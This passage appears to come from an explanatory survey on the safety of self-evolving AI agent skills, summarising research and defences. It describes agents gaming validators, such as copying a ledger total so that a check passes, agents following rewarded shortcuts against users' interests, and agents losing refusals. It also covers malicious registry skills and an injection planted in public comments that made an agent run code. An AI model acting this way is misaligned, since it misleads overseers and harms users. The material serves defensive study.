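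Random variation can mislead a validator too. In Ma and colleagues' SkillClaw experiment, Qwen3-Max judged its own edits. On two nights, the system retested an unchanged set of skills, got a higher score and marked the set as accepted. The reported score then rose from 30.00% to 34.55% for search tasks and from 24.00% to 32.00% for safety tasks.

A model also wrote the rubrics in Skill-V, but the system had evidence from outside the model because the environment determined whether each task succeeded. For invoices, that evidence could be a ledger reconciled by a person or a set of invoices whose correct totals an accountant entered by hand.

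The agent can test the validator separately by giving it answers known to be wrong. It could take 20 invoices with known totals, move the decimal point in each total, and count how many the validator rejects. If the validator accepts five of them, it misses a quarter of these errors, and a skill that passes it may still have the fault. The set should include invoices where the net amount and tax have the same error as the total, because a check on the sum will miss those.

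## Can skills that each look safe add up to unsafe behaviour?

A skill can work as described and still contribute to harm. Its test may reward the wrong result, or the agent may combine it with another skill in a way nobody reviewed. If the skill comes from a shared repository, its author may have hidden a second purpose in it.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

Suppose the validator for monthly_report compares the report's total with the ledger. The agent could pass by copying the total from the ledger instead of adding up the invoices. The two would then agree every month, even when someone had left an invoice out of the ledger, so the accountant could no longer catch such mistakes by comparing them. If the agent stored this trick as a general skill for making totals agree, it could reuse the skill on supplier statements and tax returns.

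*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow shortcuts in stored experience. In 40 cases, seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received records of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. The leading models chose what had scored well in the past over the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of cases. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe response. The researchers wrote the records, so the experiment shows that models follow such patterns but not how often the patterns arise.

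In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

Those records are episodic memories. Stored strategies are closer to skills, and they can also make a model less cautious. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from ordinary software repairs. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Telling the model to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

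### Reusing a skill in a riskier task

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write and reuse their own tools, which are code skills. Each of the 25 cases had two tasks. For example, the agent might write a function to unpack an archive in the first task, then receive an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent behaved unsafely in the second task and attributed each unsafe run to one of two causes. Either the stored function was vulnerable, or the agent used a sound function unsafely, usually by skipping a security check.

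| Model | Vulnerable function | Unsafe use of a sound function | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |

The average is 65.5%, but the main results include no baseline in which agents write new code for the second task. Models often write vulnerable code even when they aren't reusing any, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk comes from reuse. Each case is worth 4 percentage points, so most differences between the models are too small to interpret. The model with the lowest rate was also the judge, and all eight models are now old.

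A function can be acceptable in one task and unsafe in another. In one example, an agent wrote a function that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The function left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

### Two permitted actions

An accounts agent may need to read suppliers' bank details and to email customers. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they allow the agent to email a supplier's bank details to a customer.

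Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for pairs of skills that seem safe separately but not together. They studied 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry for the agent program OpenClaw. They labelled each skill with its capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Individually, 651 of the skills had no forbidden combination. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of those pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

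Most of these were false alarms. The labels came from a text-matching program, which could mistake a sentence in the documentation for a real capability. After a person checked 200 examples, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the flagged combinations were real risks. The reviewer could see two models' verdicts before judging the examples, which may have influenced the result.

If that rate also applies to whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky. Ten randomly chosen skills form 45 pairs, so they would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. Twenty skills form 190 pairs and would contain about 7.6.

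Two skills that are risky together can make an unsafe action possible without making an agent more willing to take it. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, and changed only the skills in the prompt. The models agreed in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair.

#### What agents do with both skills

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would connect two skills on their own. In 150 simulated cases, one skill could find a target, such as a device, and another could change it. Agents made a harmful change in 33.6% of attempts when they had both skills, compared with 0% when they had only the first and 1.4% when they had only the second.

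This comparison exaggerates the effect of combining skills. An attempt counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target that the first had found, so an agent with one skill could almost never meet that definition. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills and no explicit instruction to chain them, the rate of harmful attempts was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% for Opus 4.6, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

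A favourable assessment from one skill can also lead an agent to accept something unsafe. In another test, a review skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The average installation rate across five models rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate with the endorsement, at 25.2%. In a third test, models approved 15.7% of risky requests after reading unrelated text, but 34.0% after another skill had assessed the request favourably without authorising it. A harness could reduce both problems by recording who approved an action and exactly what the approval covers.

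#### Following the data

A list of capabilities doesn't show whether information can travel from one skill to another. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tracks this flow. It links two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output and pass it to the second in a suitable form. It then looks for paths that carry private or untrusted data to a dangerous operation.

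Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean, the program found 612 dangerous chains. In one chain, the agent used a skill to read public comments on a software project, and text planted there by an attacker led it to run unwanted code through a second skill. Attacks on the chains succeeded 79.2% of the time on average, across three agent programs with three models each. Only 13.7% of the chains consisted entirely of skills that another scanner also rated safe. In the rest, checking each skill separately would have raised a concern about at least one, though not about the combination.

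The evidence on combinations of skills is still limited. All three experiments date from 2026, and none measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use. They also use skills that people published or researchers prepared for the test, so they don't show what happens when an agent builds its own hierarchy of skills.

#### Useful skills and harmful requests

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested skills distilled from agents' own successful runs, but not whether combining those skills caused the unsafe behaviour. They used five small models, including gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.4-nano, on three benchmarks. The skills raised success on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, they also raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by 10.3 points.

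The content of the skills affected how often agents acted unsafely. On harmful requests, agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs with relevant skills, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Refining the skills on harmless tasks made them more useful but raised the rate of unsafe actions by another 4.9 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues found no such increase, perhaps because their models could already download and run a program. The skills in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have supplied steps that small models would otherwise have got wrong. The experiments also measured different things, since Wang's six models only had to agree to the request, while Zhang's agents had to act.

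### Skills from a shared repository

In early 2026, security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on the ClawHub registry, 677 of them published by a single account. Jiang and colleagues describe how the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, copied popular skills under nearly identical names and used broad descriptions so that agents would select them for many tasks. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency keys and access keys for language models. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, because the registry's most downloaded skill contained nine vulnerabilities and someone had faked 4,000 of its downloads.

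A separate audit by Snyk, a security company, found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of published skills. Jiang and colleagues also call this the malicious-skill rate, but many flaws are honest mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how many authors meant harm.

If match_invoice came from a registry and secretly copied each invoice to a stranger, monthly_report would leak every invoice in the folder. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent could also use a malicious skill as a template for new skills. They present this as a risk, not as something that happened in ClawHavoc.

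Agents have been poor at spotting malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid it in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the time. When explicitly told to check for safety, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the time, but the test contained only malicious samples, so it doesn't show how many harmless projects the model would have rejected. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested newer models on real third-party skills. GPT-5.4 carried out risky actions without recognising the risk in 16.7% of runs, compared with 48.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI.

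### Which defences help?

One defence is to limit permissions for the whole plan instead of for each skill. Wang and colleagues propose a check that adds up the capabilities of all installed skills and warns the user, or blocks the installation, when a new skill completes a forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond. But an accounts agent has to read files and send emails, so the check would warn about or block skills that the office needs.

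A more precise method attaches permissions to the data and lets each skill narrow them but never widen them. For example:

```
bank details from the supplier file    {compare, pay}
match_invoice allows                   {compare, report, pay}
permissions that remain                {compare, pay}
remind_customer needs                  {send}    -> blocked
```

The agent could still email a customer's own balance if that value were labelled with the "send" permission. This works only if the labels are correct and stay attached when a model paraphrases the information.

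Provenance records show where a skill came from. A digital signature can prove who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is safe. After ClawHavoc, reliable records could have helped users find every skill from the account with 677 packages. An agent that rewrites a shared skill should record where the original came from, since the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new version.

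Running a skill in a sandbox limits what its code can reach. If read_invoice can access only one folder and has no network connection, a hidden step in its code can't send the invoice anywhere. But the agent can still pass the skill's output to another skill that has network access. Sandboxing also offers little protection against written instructions, because they act through the model's context rather than running as separate programs.

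Reviewing combinations addresses that gap, but a library of 200 skills has 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million groups of three. Li and colleagues reduce the work by searching only paths that data can follow. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a guard that examines each tool call before it runs. It lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points while keeping some of the skills' benefit on harmless tasks. A guard for the accounts agent would need to track where an email's contents came from, because the call that sends it can look ordinary.

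None of these permission checks would catch the report that copies its total from the ledger, because it only reads data it is allowed to read. Catching it requires a better test or a person who reads the skill.

### Are readable skills easier to oversee?

Readable skills are easier to repair than weights. A person can find the line that copies the ledger's total, delete it and confirm that it is gone. People can also switch off stored experience altogether, which eliminated the unsafe responses in Shao and colleagues' 40 cases. But when a 7-billion-parameter model became less safe after training itself, extra safety training raised its safe-response rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

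But reading a skill doesn't always reveal what an agent will do with it. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) points out that written instructions have no behaviour until a model reads them, so a test always covers the skill and the model together. In *SkillAudit* (2026), the share of risks confirmed by run-time tests ranged from 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 53% with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The findings of a review with one model may therefore not hold for another. *SkillFuzz* (2026) argues that a plan made with several skills loaded can't be predicted from the plans made with each skill alone, though it examines plans, not actions.

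Building skills in layers can make review easier or harder. If twenty skills call read_invoice, a reviewer can check its code once instead of reading twenty copies. But if each skill calls three different skills in the layer below, understanding a skill with three layers beneath it could mean reading 40 skills, including the skill itself. Frequent edits add to the work. If monthly_report calls read_invoice and an agent rewrites read_invoice every night, yesterday's approval of monthly_report can be out of date.

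People can't review every edit at that pace, so they have to choose which ones most need review. Shao and colleagues recommend human approval for high-stakes operations. In the accounts office, the agent could be allowed to change how a report looks without asking, while a person would have to approve any change that affects which bank account receives a payment, including changes to the skills that pay_invoice relies on.
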